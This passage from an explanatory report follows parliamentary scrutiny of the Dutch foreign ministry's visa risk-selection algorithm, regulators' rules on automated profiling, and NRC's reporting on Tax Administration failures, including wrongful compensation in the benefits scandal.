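Members of parliament pursued the matter for at least six months. *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Podt and Hoekstra, 2023) records questions submitted on 1 May and answered on 7 June. On 11 May the foreign affairs committee asked for a separate letter about the visa problems that NRC had described, and it had to send a reminder in September. On 20 October Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the ministry had ordered the statistical test that Privacy Management Partners considered necessary. The ministry's reply to the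 committee, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023), is dated 26 October and puts the risk of discrimination by the algorithm first on its list of subjects.

The ministry became more open. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) reported in a June 2025 memo that it had found no high-risk AI and one "impactful" algorithm in a ministry-wide inventory. Its consular and visa directorate had published that algorithm, almost certainly IOB, in 2023. The system's entry in the public register was still online in June 2026, which suggests that the ministry had kept the system but is weak evidence of daily use. The entry mentions an assessment of the system's effects on human rights, but the data protection assessment is not public.

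*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh et al., 2025) summarises the advice in which the AP clarified the general rules in October 2024. Agencies need no special law for automated risk selection if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. The AP also expects agencies to investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and check for it periodically. Under IOB, a person decides on each visa, which helps the ministry meet the first requirement. The delay is harder to defend because the selection itself causes it.

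Drouen and colleagues could not establish whether the tools used by other public bodies rested on validated statistics, and found that these bodies had generally not considered discrimination explicitly when developing them. Only 42 percent of the bodies approached answered the full questionnaire, so the results are indicative at best. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism recommended a temporary halt to data-driven profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). The recommendation concerned fraud and crime detection, so it would not automatically stop the visa system.

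### NRC's stories about the Tax Administration

Other journalists made the best-known revelations about the Tax Administration. Their reporting on the benefits scandal won Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws and Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw the 2020 Tegel for investigative journalism. *Dit zijn de winnaars van De Tegels* (Veerkamp, 2020) lists the winners in every category, and Rengers is not among them.

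NRC has published several of its own investigations into the Tax Administration. In October 2022 it reported that the agency often could not trace which information its employees had looked up, making it almost impossible to prove that someone had passed data to criminals. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority can't trace corrupt employee's searches through citizens' data* (2022), the agency used some 900 computer systems, most of which were not linked, and many did not log searches. A member of parliament asked for an official explanation the next day. The state secretary responded nine months later in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) and acknowledged that the Netherlands was not immune to corruption.

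Another NRC story warned that the Tax Administration's outdated computer systems were endangering public finances. Two Christian Democrat members of parliament asked about it, and the state secretary, Marnix van Rij, sent his answers in March 2023 with a covering letter, Rijksoverheid's *Aanbiedingsbrief bij antwoorden op Kamervragen over het bericht 'Overheidsfinanciën in gevaar door* (2023). In July 2025, Stokmans and Vermeulen wrote in NRC about the difficulty of replacing two crucial systems, in *Belastingdienst staat voor dilemma bij vervangen van twee cruciale computersystemen* (2025). Since other NRC reporters also covered this subject, Rengers may not have written the earlier stories.

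In June 2026 NRC reported on the compensation for the benefits scandal. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the findings, which are based on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. According to these sources, at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people who had received compensation were not victims. Each of those 20,000 had received €30,000 or more, which implies a total of at least €600 million.

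The dispute is about "stop letters", which warned parents that the Tax Administration was about to stop their benefit and gave them a chance to respond. The government compensated parents who said they hadn't received one. Officials warned from the start that records showed many of these parents had been sent a letter, but the responsible politicians blocked the use of the records. The Government Audit Service later concluded that the records' accuracy was not in doubt.

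That is strong evidence that the government ignored a relevant source. The figure of 20,000 is less certain, because a record that a letter was sent does not prove the parent received it or got a fair hearing. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said it could not reach a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe the parents because officials widely assumed at the time that the letter records were incomplete.
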